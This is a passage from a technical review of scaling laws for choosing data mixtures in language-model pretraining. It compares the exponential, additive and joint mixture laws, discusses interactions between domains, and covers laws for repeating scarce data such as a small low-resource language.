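Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, tested the exponential law on six combinations of two, three or seven sources from SlimPajama. They trained models with 160 million parameters on various mixtures and fitted the law to the resulting losses. It fitted very well, with an average R² of 0.991. The runs were short, at roughly 80 to 660 million tokens. For three sources, the team fitted five constants per target to ten mixtures, so a high R² was to be expected.

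They also studied Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE, which change the weights during training and do not start from an explicit law. The team showed that their update rules amount to assuming a linear law for each stage of training:

new loss on i = old loss on i − Σ_j A_ij h_j

Here A_ij is the improvement on domain i from training on domain j. This form also fitted well, with an average R² of 0.947. The problem was in the values of A_ij, which each method sets by a shortcut:

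- Skill-It measures how much training on each domain alone improves the others, then uses those results throughout the run.
- DoReMi compares each domain's loss with that of a reference model. It sets A_ij to zero for any two different domains, which assumes that no domain helps another.
- DoGE compares the directions in which two domains would change the model's parameters.

Chen and colleagues estimated the correct values by training on a range of mixtures from the same point in a run. The values the methods used were often far from these estimates. Methods with closer values tended to improve more on equal weights, although closeness explained only about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). In the worst case, DoReMi raised the average perplexity from 41.6 to 48.5.

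This criticism does not apply to the law of Ye and colleagues, whose constants are fitted to complete training runs. The law can still give poor weights when there are too few runs or they are too short. With ten full-length extra runs, its weights beat equal weights in four of the six settings, but for seven sources they did worse, with a perplexity of 28.1 against 26.4. When the extra runs together were limited to half the length of the final run, the perplexity for seven sources rose to 37.7.

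The paper's own method, also called Aioli, estimates A_ij during the final run. It alternates briefly between mixtures that each favour one domain, records how the losses change and updates the mixture weights. It beat equal weights in all six settings without extra runs, but it lowered perplexity by only 0.27 points on average.

### Use in 2026

In their April 2026 survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues describe equal weights and weights proportional to the size of each source as strong baselines that take almost no compute. They conclude that fitted laws and regressions often find better mixtures but need many small runs first. Adding a source or changing the target can require new runs.

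The survey also finds no standard set of domains, models and targets for comparing methods, which makes many published rankings unreliable. For example, Ge and colleagues report that a model trained on their mixture needed half as many steps to match the baseline as one trained on Ye and colleagues' mixture. But Ye and colleagues had chosen their weights for the Pile, while the comparison used SlimPajama.

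Some newer methods avoid training on mixtures. MixMin and Mixtures of Data Experts train one model on each domain and average the models' predicted probabilities, weighted by the mixture weights. This average approximates the predictions of a model trained on the mixture, so testing new weights requires no further training. The approximation is inexact because separate models cannot learn from each other's data.

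The survey criticises the nested procedure for accumulating errors and for leaving out how mixture, model size and training length interact. For instance, code and mathematics can lower the loss quickly in a short run but add less in a long one, where varied web text becomes more valuable. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that the exponential law describes only one model size, so reaching a larger one requires extra runs at several sizes. Recent laws therefore tend to include model size and the number of tokens directly, which makes their formulas more complicated.

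## Laws that combine model size, tokens and mixture weights

A mixture law that includes N and D can use runs of many sizes in a single fit, with no need for nested steps. Shukor and colleagues built two such laws by letting the constants of the Chinchilla law depend on the mixture weights h. They expected the loss on a target domain to follow a Chinchilla law for any fixed mixture, so in general

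L(N, D, h) = E(h) + A(h) / N^α(h) + B(h) / D^β(h)

The two laws include simple formulas for how the constants change with the mixture weights h, so they can predict the loss for a new mixture. Fitting the five constants separately for each mixture would not allow this.

### The additive and joint laws

In the additive law, only the constant term depends on the mixture:

L = E + 1 / S(h) + A / N^α + B / D^β, where S(h) = Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i

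C_i measures how much training domain i helps with the target, and γ_i sets how quickly its benefit levels off. With k domains, the law has 5 + 2k constants for each target, or 19 for seven domains. Unlike BiMix, the law predicts a finite loss for a domain with no training data, because the other domains still contribute to S(h).

The joint law keeps this term and also lets the mixture change A and B:

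A(h) = (Σ_i P_i h_i)^p and B(h) = (Σ_i Q_i h_i)^q

This adds 2k constants, for a total of 5 + 4k, or 33 for seven domains. The exponents α and β are the same for all mixtures. The joint law reduces to the additive law when p and q are 1, every P_i equals A, and every Q_i equals B. A properly fitted joint law therefore matches the runs used for fitting at least as well as the additive law does, and only held-out runs can show whether the extra constants are useful.

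### Why the best mixture can change with scale

At the best mixture, moving a little weight from one domain to another must leave the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to h_i must therefore be the same for every domain with a positive weight. In the additive law it is

∂L/∂h_i = −γ_i C_i h_i^(γ_i − 1) / S(h)²

N and D do not appear, so the best mixture is the same for every model size and training length. This remains true for the average loss on several targets. In the joint law, the derivative has two more terms:

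∂L/∂h_i = −γ_i C_i h_i^(γ_i − 1) / S(h)² + p P_i (Σ_j P_j h_j)^(p − 1) / N^α + q Q_i (Σ_j Q_j h_j)^(q − 1) / D^β

For small models and short runs, the terms containing A(h) and B(h) are large, and the best mixture gives more weight to domains that reduce them. As model size N and token count D grow, both terms shrink, and the best mixture approaches the one that minimises 1/S(h).

Here is an invented example with two training domains, in which the mixture affects only these two terms:

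1 / (4 h_1^0.5 + 3 h_2^0.5) + (500 h_1 + 400 h_2) / N^0.35

Domain 1 is better for the constant term, while domain 2 is better for the capacity term.

| Parameters | Best weight for domain 1 | Loss added by using 64% instead (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 34% | 0.012 |
| 10 billion | 49% | 0.002 |
| 100 billion | 57% | 0.0005 |
| Unlimited | 64% | 0 |

The best weight changes a lot with model size, so an additive law that gave 64% at every size would be wrong about the mixture. Still, using that weight at 1 billion parameters would raise the loss by only 0.012 nats.

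### Fitting the constants and finding the weights

Hoffmann and colleagues could start their fit from a grid of points because they had only five constants. An eight-domain joint law has 37, and five starting values for each would give about 7 × 10^25 starting points. Shukor and colleagues instead draw starting points at random and use a method called basin-hopping. A standard optimiser adjusts the constants until it reaches a local minimum. The program then makes a random jump, runs the optimiser again from there and repeats this many times. In a test with 1,062 measurements and three domains, basin-hopping reached a good fit with far fewer optimiser runs than starting afresh each time.

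The fit minimises the Huber loss, with a threshold of 0.001, averaged over the runs. In the original Chinchilla fit, averaging the loss helped cause the optimiser to stop early, so the optimiser's tolerance matters here too.

Once the team has the constants, it finds the best weights with mirror descent. Each step multiplies every weight by exp(−η ∂L/∂h_i), where η is the step size, and then divides all the weights by their sum, so they stay positive and add up to one. In the two-domain example with unlimited parameters, a step with η = 5 from equal weights moves domain 1 from 50% to 53.6%, and further steps bring it to 64%.

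For several targets, the method minimises the sum of their fitted laws, each multiplied by a target weight that reflects the target's importance. The best training weights usually differ from the target weights. For four equally important domains of the Pile, the additive law gave training weights of 0.34, 0.17, 0.32 and 0.17. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* gives a possible reason. In its theory, competition for model capacity alone would make the best training weights equal to the target weights. But a model also has to see enough examples of each skill to learn it accurately, and this shifts the best training weights towards domains that are harder to learn.

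### The language test

The main language experiment used the seven domains of SlimPajama.

| Use | Parameters | Training tokens | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 412 million | 4–20 billion | 60 |
| Fit | 834 million | 7–26 billion | 40 |
| Fit | 1.1 billion | 7–36 billion | 40 |
| Fit | 1.4 billion | 13–46 billion | 20 |
| Test | 3 billion | 20–100 billion | 4 |
| Test | 7 billion | up to 150 billion | 1 |

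The learning rate stayed constant after warm-up, so the team could measure the loss at several points in one run and use each measurement as the result for a different value of D. With a falling learning rate, each value would have needed its own run.

The table shows the MRE for each target. Shukor and colleagues label the detailed test errors as 3-billion-parameter results and give no separate error for the 7-billion-parameter model.

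| Target | Additive, fitted runs | Joint, fitted runs | Additive, test | Joint, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.50% | 0.39% | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 0.65% | 0.54% | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| CommonCrawl | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| StackExchange | 0.51% | 0.38% | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 0.92% | 0.57% | 4.45% | 2.09% |
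| Average | 0.49% | 0.37% | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The joint law fits better on every domain, as it must, but predicts the larger models less accurately on five of the seven. Its lower average test error comes entirely from Wikipedia. Without Wikipedia, the average is 0.89% for the additive law and 1.17% for the joint law. The joint law seems to overfit, at least on GitHub, where its test error is more than twice the additive law's.

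An error of 0.3% on C4 is excellent, but 4.45% on Wikipedia is large for a law meant to compare mixtures. At a loss of 2 nats, a 4.45% error is about 0.09 nats, which is more than many changes of mixture alter the loss. The error would not affect the choice between mixtures if it were the same for all of them, but four test mixtures are too few to measure a rank correlation with any confidence.

The extrapolation was also fairly short. The largest test model had five times as many parameters as the largest fitted model, and its run used about 16 times as much compute, compared with almost 200 times in the Chinchilla test.

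The fit took about 2.5 × 10^22 operations, more than the test, which took 7.2 × 10^21 for the four 3-billion-parameter runs and 6.3 × 10^21 for the 7-billion-parameter run. With the compute used for the fit, a developer could have trained 14 models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and picked the best mixture.

### Images, code and other tests

The joint law did better in other experiments. For models that process both text and images, the team fitted the laws on models with 106 to 932 million parameters and tested them on models with 2.3 and 8 billion. For vision models, the fit used sizes from 89 to 531 million parameters, and the test used a size of 1.1 billion. Both tests took more compute than the fits.

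| Experiment | Target | Additive, test MRE | Joint, test MRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Text | 0.44% | 0.37% |
| Multimodal | Documents with text and images | 0.48% | 0.42% |
| Multimodal | Image captions | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Vision | Noisy web captions | 1.20% | 0.63% |
| Vision | Synthetic captions | 6.19% | 5.94% |
| Vision | High-quality set 1 | 2.02% | 1.18% |
| Vision | High-quality set 2 | 0.79% | 1.06% |

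In a smaller language experiment, the team used four Pile domains: Wikipedia, GitHub, StackExchange and a collection of old books. At 1.3 billion parameters, the joint law had a lower error than the other law on all four, averaging 0.90% against 1.26%. When the team repeated the experiment with a falling learning rate, which developers normally use, the errors were 0.54% and 0.76%. The two schedules led to almost the same recommended weights.

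The joint law therefore has an advantage in several settings, but not in the one with the most domains. It has 33 constants with seven domains, compared with 21 with four, so it can overfit more easily. The domains and model designs also differed between the experiments, so the number of constants may not fully explain the result.

The team also compared the additive law with earlier laws at a fixed scale of 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. They fitted each law to 25 mixtures and tested it on 59 others. The average error over the four domains was 0.17% for the additive law, 0.33% for the exponential law of Ye and colleagues and 1.12% for RegMix's linear regression. BiMix had an average error of 1.16% in a similar test with varying numbers of tokens. The comparison with RegMix is less informative because RegMix works better with decision trees than with linear regression.

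### Simpler and fuller laws

Shukor and colleagues tried two alternatives. A simpler law replaces 1/S(h) with (Σ_i C_i h_i)^γ, so that all the domains share a single exponent. A fuller law extends the joint law by making α and β depend on the mixture too, which brings the total to 5 + 6k constants. These are the average test errors:

| Experiment | Simple | Additive | Joint | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
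| Language, seven domains | 1.70% | 1.39% | 1.30% | 1.21% |
| Multimodal | 0.70% | 0.62% | 0.58% | 0.60% |
| Vision | 2.31% | 2.55% | 2.21% | 2.04% |

The team says that the full law extrapolates worse than the joint law, except on vision data. Their averages support this for multimodal data, as does the four-domain Pile test (1.00% against 0.90%), but the full law did slightly better on the seven language domains. All the differences are small, so they give little evidence either way on whether α and β need to change with the mixture.

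The team recommends the additive law as a strong baseline for practical use because it gives the same mixture for all runs. Chen and colleagues likewise note in their survey that the joint law needs more observations for a stable fit.

### How many mixtures the fit needs

Shukor and colleagues fitted the laws to random subsets of their mixtures and predicted the rest to find out how many mixtures a fit needs. About 10 mixtures were enough for the multimodal data and for four text domains, and about 20 were enough for six or eight text domains. With very few mixtures, the additive law did slightly better than the joint law because it has fewer constants.

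The paper says this needs only 10 to 20 runs, but that is the number of mixtures. In the first two cases, the team trained models of several sizes on the mixtures and measured each at several points. The tests with six and eight domains used a single model size and left N out of the law, so they don't show how many runs a full law for eight domains needs.

The team used evenly spaced mixtures in which every domain had at least a minimum weight, which it gives as 0.1. With seven domains, this means that no domain can exceed 40%. A recommendation to use almost none of one domain, or mostly one domain, would therefore be an extrapolation in h even if N and D stayed the same.

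### Four models with 7 billion parameters

To test the recommended weights, the team also trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. One used the weights the additive law recommended to minimize average loss on the seven domains. Another used the weights it recommended to minimize loss on OpenHermes, the small high-quality dataset outside the training mixture. The third used equal weights, and the fourth used SlimPajama's original proportions.

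| Domain | For average loss | For OpenHermes | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl | 12.1% | 36.9% | 52.2% |
| C4 | 25.1% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| StackExchange | 17.9% | 13.5% | 3.3% |
| arXiv | 9.6% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| GitHub | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Books | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 17.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |

The law gave Wikipedia a weight of zero for OpenHermes, and the team raised it to 1%. If γ_i is below 1 and C_i is positive, the first small amount of a domain always lowers the predicted loss, because the derivative becomes infinite as h_i approaches zero. The zero weight therefore means that the fitted law predicted no such benefit from Wikipedia.

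Each of the two optimised models had the lowest loss on its own target. The benchmark scores below are percentages, and CORE is the median score on a group of tasks.

| Benchmark | For average loss | For OpenHermes | Equal | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 56 | 58 | 53 | 52 |
| MMLU | 32 | 37 | 30 | 25 |
| BoolQ | 60 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| ARC-easy | 71 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| ARC-challenge | 40 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
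| PIQA | 79 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| SIQA | 52 | 53 | 51 | 53 |
| HellaSwag | 72 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Winogrande | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The OpenHermes weights gave the best results overall, which supports choosing a target that resembles the intended use, but nearly all of the gain on the individual benchmarks comes from MMLU and BoolQ. On the other six, the four models average between 62.3% and 63.5%, and the model with the original proportions does best. That model scored close to chance on both MMLU, which has four answer choices, and BoolQ, which has two. Each mixture had only one run, and scores on these two benchmarks can change a lot when a model first learns to follow their format.

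In the multimodal experiments, the mixtures chosen with the additive and joint laws performed about equally well, and both beat equal weights, random weights and mixtures from earlier work. The mixture chosen with the joint law had a smaller share of documents that combine text and images as D grew, and a larger share of text for larger models. These changes brought little benefit over the additive law's fixed mixture, as in the two-domain example.

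### Does the mixture change the irreducible loss?

Taken literally, the additive law implies that the loss gap between two mixtures, in nats, is the same at every model size and training length. Chen and colleagues describe this as the mixture shifting the "loss floor". But if the target is one of the training domains, a short theoretical argument shows that the mixture can hardly move the true floor.

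With unlimited parameters and data, a model would learn the exact distribution of the mixture. Let p_i(x) be the true probability of a text x in domain i. The mixture then gives it the probability

m(x) = Σ_j h_j p_j(x) ≥ h_i p_i(x)

because none of the terms in the sum is negative. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens in the text, T, gives

−ln m(x) / T ≤ −ln p_i(x) / T − ln(h_i) / T

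On domain i, the loss of the perfect predictor of the mixture is therefore at most −ln(h_i)/T nats per token higher than that of a perfect predictor of domain i alone. The difference arises because the mixture predictor doesn't know at the start which domain the text comes from. For a weight h_i of 0.1, the bound is about 0.001 nats per token when texts are T = 2,048 tokens long, and about 0.012 when they are 200 tokens long.

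If the fitted term 1/S(h) differs by more than this between two mixtures, the excess must come from finite models and finite data. For example, the loss on a domain could contain the term 100/(h_i D)^0.3, which depends only on the number of training tokens from that domain.

| Training tokens | Term at 10% weight | Term at 40% weight | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.200 | 0.132 | 0.068 |
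| 40 billion | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.045 |
| 1 trillion | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An additive law fitted to runs of 10 to 40 billion tokens would represent the difference as a constant of about 0.055 nats, which would be about three times too large at a trillion tokens. The joint law could describe this case exactly because it allows B to depend on h.

Shukor and colleagues offer a different interpretation, based on information theory. An unlimited model's loss on the target is the entropy of the target text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the target's. They identify the changing part of 1/S(h) with the change in this divergence. The decomposition is correct, but for a target in the training mixture, the divergence is at most −ln(h_i)/T per token. The fitted term can therefore summarize the mixture's effect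 well over the range of the runs, but it need not be the divergence of an unlimited model.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* agrees with this argument. For a simplified linear model, it derives a law in which the mixture affects only the capacity and data terms, and each domain's E is constant. In the law proposed by *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, the effect of the mixture also shrinks as the model grows.

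The limit does not apply to a target outside the training mixture, such as OpenHermes. Even a model that predicts web text and code perfectly may predict a different kind of text poorly, and the mixture can then change the floor considerably, as in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' estimates for HellaSwag.

### Interactions between domains

Some kinds of data, perhaps code and mathematics, may help more together than their separate effects would suggest. The additive law can't represent this if its constants are positive, because S(h) grows as a model trains more on one domain, and 1/S(h) then falls less when another domain is added. Any two domains therefore act as partial substitutes under this law. The joint law is a little more flexible, but p and q apply to all domains, so it has no separate constant for each pair.

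*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) adds such constants to a regression on the small RegMix runs:

L(h) = Σ_i b_i h_i + Σ_(i<j) b_ij h_i h_j

The 17 domains form 136 pairs. Adding terms for these pairs improved the fit by much more than chance would explain (F = 6.51, p < 0.001). A version with fewer terms kept 63 of the pairs, which centred on the Pile's general web pages.

This is good evidence that the loss isn't a linear function of the weights, but weaker evidence of true interactions. Because the weights sum to one,

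h_1² = h_1 − h_1h_2 − h_1h_3 − …

Diminishing returns from web pages alone would therefore appear in this formula as interactions between web pages and every other domain. That could explain at least part of the pattern.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis take another approach in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, a 2025 workshop paper that they later expanded. They use existing open models instead of training new ones for the fit. The expanded study covers 52 checkpoints from six groups of models, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. It divides their training data into eight domains and measures performance on 11 benchmarks. Its first law for benchmark j is

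L_j = E_j + A_j / N^α_j + B_j / [D^β_j × Π_k (h_k D)^(γ_jk h_k)]

The exponent of D is effectively β_j + Σ_k γ_jk h_k, so the mixture changes how fast additional data improves performance. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the fitted data exponent falls from 0.45 to 0.18 when the training data contains no code.

A second law adds a constant σ_kl for each pair of domains. It replaces D in the D^β_j factor with an effective number of tokens:

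ln D_eff = ln D + Σ_(k<l) (γ_jk + γ_jl) σ_kl s_kl

Here s_kl is roughly the smaller of the two domains' rescaled amounts, so a pair has no effect if either domain is absent. If γ_jk + γ_jl is 0.5, σ_kl is 2 and s_kl is 0.2, the pair has the same effect as 22% more tokens. The values of σ are the same for all benchmarks, so a positive σ_kl helps only on benchmarks where γ_jk + γ_jl is positive.

The largest fitted interactions were between code and science (2.55) and between code and mathematics (2.40). Mathematics and books had the clearest negative interaction. Text similarity does not seem to explain the synergy between domains, because web pages and books were more similar than code and mathematics but showed none.

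The pair terms hardly improved the predictions. On held-out models, the median R² rose from 0.906 to 0.912, while the mean fell from 0.906 to 0.903. The exponential law of Ye and colleagues, with added terms for N and D, had a median of 0.910, and the additive law 0.847. The team computed these values on benchmark results it had converted to ranks and rescaled, so they are not comparable with an R² for loss in nats.

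The data also contain little information about how pairs of domains interact. Two combinations of the eight domains account for 95% of the variation in the mixtures, and the model groups differ in more than their data. With 28 interactions to estimate, many different sets of values could fit almost equally well. The estimate for web pages and question-and-answer sites is more credible because it was about the same when the team used only the 30 checkpoints from a more controlled set of experiments.

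To test the law, the team trained small models on mixtures that the law predicted would be especially good or bad for the benchmarks HumanEval, GSM8K (mathematics problems) and IFEval (instruction following). The results are in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Equal weights | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
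| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. Some of these were easy to get right. For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopaedia text. Equal weights beat the predicted best mixture once and lost to the predicted worst twice.

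The team chose these mixtures with the first law, which has no pair terms, so the experiment does not test for synergy. A direct test would compare models trained on the same total number of tokens, with extra code, extra mathematics, both or neither.

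## Repeating scarce data within a mixture

The laws of Shukor and colleagues assume that every domain has enough text for whatever weight the developer chooses, but a small domain soon runs out. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of Swahili and plans a run of 1 trillion tokens. At a weight of 0.1%, the model processes each Swahili token once. At 1% it processes each one ten times, and the additional 9 billion tokens contain nothing new. If U is the number of distinct tokens in the domain, the number of passes over it is

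r = hD / U

When r is above 1, h and D no longer determine how much distinct text the model is trained on. If 10 billion distinct tokens of Swahili were available, the same h and D would result in a single pass over the Swahili data and probably a lower loss.

### The value of a repeated token

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* proposes replacing D in the Chinchilla law with effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones. It assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. After x extra passes, another repeated token is then worth e^(−λx) of a fresh one. Adding this up over all D/U − 1 extra passes gives, for D above U,

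D_eff = U [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

Here D is the number of tokens from the repeated source alone. The constant λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If λ is close to zero, D_eff is close to D, so repeats are almost as good as new text. For any larger λ, the exponential term approaches zero as D grows, and D_eff approaches a ceiling of U(1 + 1/λ).

As an illustration, take U = 1 billion, D = 10 billion and λ = 0.5:

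D_eff = 1 + (1 − e^(−4.5)) / 0.5 ≈ 2.98 billion

The ceiling is 3 billion, so further passes would add almost nothing. The value fitted in the paper is much lower, at about 0.065.

| Passes over 1 billion tokens | Effective data, λ = 0.5 | Effective data, λ = 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 billion | 1.00 billion |
| 2 | 1.79 billion | 1.97 billion |
| 4 | 2.55 billion | 3.73 billion |
| 10 | 2.98 billion | 7.81 billion |
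| 16 | 3.00 billion | 10.6 billion |
| Unlimited | 3.00 billion | 16.4 billion |

ATLAS, a later law for multilingual training, uses the same function.

### Repetition with a single source

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In its main experiments, the only training data was a subset of C4, repeated in full. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. Four epochs became a common rule of thumb, though the study also found worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs and rapidly shrinking ones after that.

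The new law, which also discounts parameters beyond the best number for U tokens, had an R² of 0.78 on the 182 runs used for the fit, compared with 0.14 for a Chinchilla law that treats repeated tokens as fresh. But the team removed most of the runs in which more repetition raised the loss, arguing that a developer can stop training before that happens. The saturating function can therefore show that repetition stops helping, but not that it raises the loss.

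Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token in full and add a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P (D/U − 1) N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with model size, and shrinks as the supply of text grows. A version with three more constants leads to a different choice of model size and epochs than the 2023 law. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the optimum was 950 million parameters and seven epochs under the 2023 law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under the penalty law. When the team trained both models, the larger had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller 19.3.

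Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, also found that repetition can be harmful. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than one epoch on the same text. A formula that only discounts repeated tokens cannot produce this result.

### Scarce text mixed with plentiful text

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million non-embedding parameters on mixtures in which only the target domain repeats. In the main experiments, the team limited German web text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with English web text that did not repeat. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter and tried 19 to 27 mixture weights for German at most combinations of model size and German supply. They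 repeated the experiment with French and Swahili, and ran others with mathematics, Wikipedia, scientific papers and filtered web text.

The best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20. The model learned little German when German's weight in the mixture was too low, and when it was too high, the German loss fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted. In a comparison with about 60 billion tokens of German, none of them repeated, a higher German weight always gave a lower German loss, so English helped the model learn German only because German text was scarce.

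Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached lower losses. The average score on seven German benchmarks rose from 37.2% for the smallest model with 50 million German tokens to 42.6% for a 539-million-parameter model with 1 billion German tokens. As the German supply increased, so did the best German weight, and the smallest model's average English score fell from 43.7% to 39.7%.

The team's law for effective data applies the saturating function only to the target text:

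D_eff = (1 − h)D + τU [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(r − 1))) / λ]

The first term counts generic tokens, which are always fresh. The constant τ is the value of a fresh target token relative to a generic one. The loss on the target is then

L = E + C/N^β + B N^δ / D_eff^α + γh

N^δ makes the penalty for a shortage of data greater for larger models, and γh adds a further penalty for a high target weight. The law has nine constants, or six for a single model size.

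The formula shows why so many passes can be worthwhile. Raising h replaces fresh generic tokens with repeated target tokens. Leaving γ aside, this increases effective data as long as τ exp(−λ(r − 1)) is above 1, so the best number of passes is

r = 1 + (ln τ) / λ

provided the run is long enough for that many. If a German token is worth five English ones for predicting German and λ is 0.1, the best number is about 17. By the last pass, a German token has lost 80% of its value and is worth the same as a new English one.

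### Why 15 to 20 is more than four

Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher number to the generic data, which acts as a regulariser (it limits overfitting). Between passes over the same German text, the model has to predict new English text, so it has less opportunity to memorise the German.

This explanation is plausible, but the two figures measure different things. Repeated text remains almost as good as new text of the same kind for roughly four epochs, whereas 15 to 20 passes gives the lowest loss when no new German text is available. Single-source training can also reach its lowest loss long after four epochs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that 59 epochs gave the lowest loss for a 146-million-parameter model with 100 million distinct tokens.

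The experiments also don't isolate the effect of English. Sedova and colleagues report that overfitting starts at the same number of passes, regardless of how a run reaches that number. If English strongly limited overfitting, a run with a larger share of English should make more passes over the scarce data before overfitting.

The number of useful passes also depends on the learning rate, which the team, like Shukor and colleagues, kept constant after warm-up. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* and found that data can be repeated the most when the rate stays constant. The earlier the rate starts to fall, the fewer passes it takes before the loss rises. Developers usually lower the rate during training, so 15 to 20 passes may be too many for an ordinary run.

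### Model size, budget and supply

Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes over the target data rose with the total number of training tokens. At the same number of tokens, larger models did best with fewer passes because they memorise repeated text faster. The best number was higher when there was less target data, since more passes are then the only way to give that data a useful share of the training.

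A lower weight in a longer training run can give about the same number of passes over the scarce data. With 50 million German tokens available, the best German weight was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. The larger model trained on more than five times as many tokens, so both weights meant about 20 passes over the German data.

Other studies seem to disagree about model size mainly because they hold different quantities fixed. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition depends almost entirely on the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. Each extra pass therefore becomes more harmful as the model grows if the supply of distinct tokens stays fixed, but not if the supply grows with the model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained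 Pretraining*, tested a fixed supply of 100 million target tokens that always made up 80% of the mixture.

| Study | Held fixed as models grow | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, single source | Supply | Falls from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
| Chai and Xiong, single source | Supply per parameter | Barely changes |
| Wang and Kanamori, mathematical text | Supply and target weight | 16 beats 8 at 50 million parameters, 8 beats 16 at 80 and 520 million |
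| Li, Gu and colleagues, four domains | Training tokens per parameter | Rises slightly, within a range of about 3 to 6 |

Choosing the wrong number of passes over the scarce data can raise the loss and waste compute. Wang and Kanamori found that models with 520 million parameters reached a loss about 0.5 nats lower with 8 passes than with 16, using half the training tokens. The 8-pass run had the lower loss in all 12 pairs of runs.

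The low numbers in the last row are harder to reconcile with 15 to 20, because the main experiments behind them also used a constant learning rate. The best number was highest for mathematics and lowest for medical text and Wikipedia. It hardly depended on the supply, whereas Sedova and colleagues found that supply had a clear effect. The two teams used different data, optimisers and ranges of supply, so a developer shouldn't treat either team's range of best numbers as a general rule.

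### Predicting the largest model

Sedova and colleagues tested their law by fitting it to smaller models and predicting results at the largest size. For German, they used models of 101 to 340 million parameters to predict results at 539 million. For mathematics, they used models of up to 539 million parameters to predict results at 805 million (936 million with embeddings). Their R² counts runs with many passes and a high target weight more heavily.

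They also measured the share of training tokens a developer would waste by following each formula's recommended mixture. If that mixture needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that the best weights tested reach after 7.4 billion, the waste is 26%. A recommendation outside the range of tested weights counts as 100% waste.

| Formula | R², German | R², mathematics | Waste, German | Waste, mathematics |
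|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of Sedova and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.73 | 58% | 24% |
| Repeated tokens count as fresh | 0.59 | 0.71 | 100% | 97% |
| Repetition weakens the data exponent | 0.56 | 0.69 | 100% | 22% |
| One saturating function for all tokens | −0.23 | −0.77 | 100% | 84% |

The new law is the only one that avoids a very poor result on both datasets, but wasting 58% of the tokens is still a lot. The measure is strict because a small difference in loss late in training corresponds to many tokens.

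The results for the other languages show that predicting losses well isn't enough. At 539 million parameters, the law had an R² of 0.93 for French and 0.69 for Swahili. Yet every formula wasted at least 94% of the tokens in both languages, because the recommended weights were outside the tested range. The team attributes this to the narrow range of weights tested at that size, so these two tests provide little evidence about how good the recommendations were.

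The formula may also be part of the problem. In the experiments, larger models needed fewer passes. But if γ is positive, minimising the loss over h gives a larger model slightly more passes for the same D and U, because N^δ makes effective data more important relative to γh.

The law did better when the team fitted it separately to each model size, using the first half of training to predict the second. The median waste was 26%, compared with 31% for the formula with a weakening exponent and 88% for the one that counts repeated data as new. But in one run in ten, following the law wasted at least about three quarters of the tokens.

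With two scarce domains, the team used the law to choose a separate number of passes for each, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for scientific papers. This gave a lower average loss than the best mixture that weighted the two domains in proportion to how much data each had. Many other combinations of passes did nearly as well, so a rough estimate may be enough.

### InfoLaw

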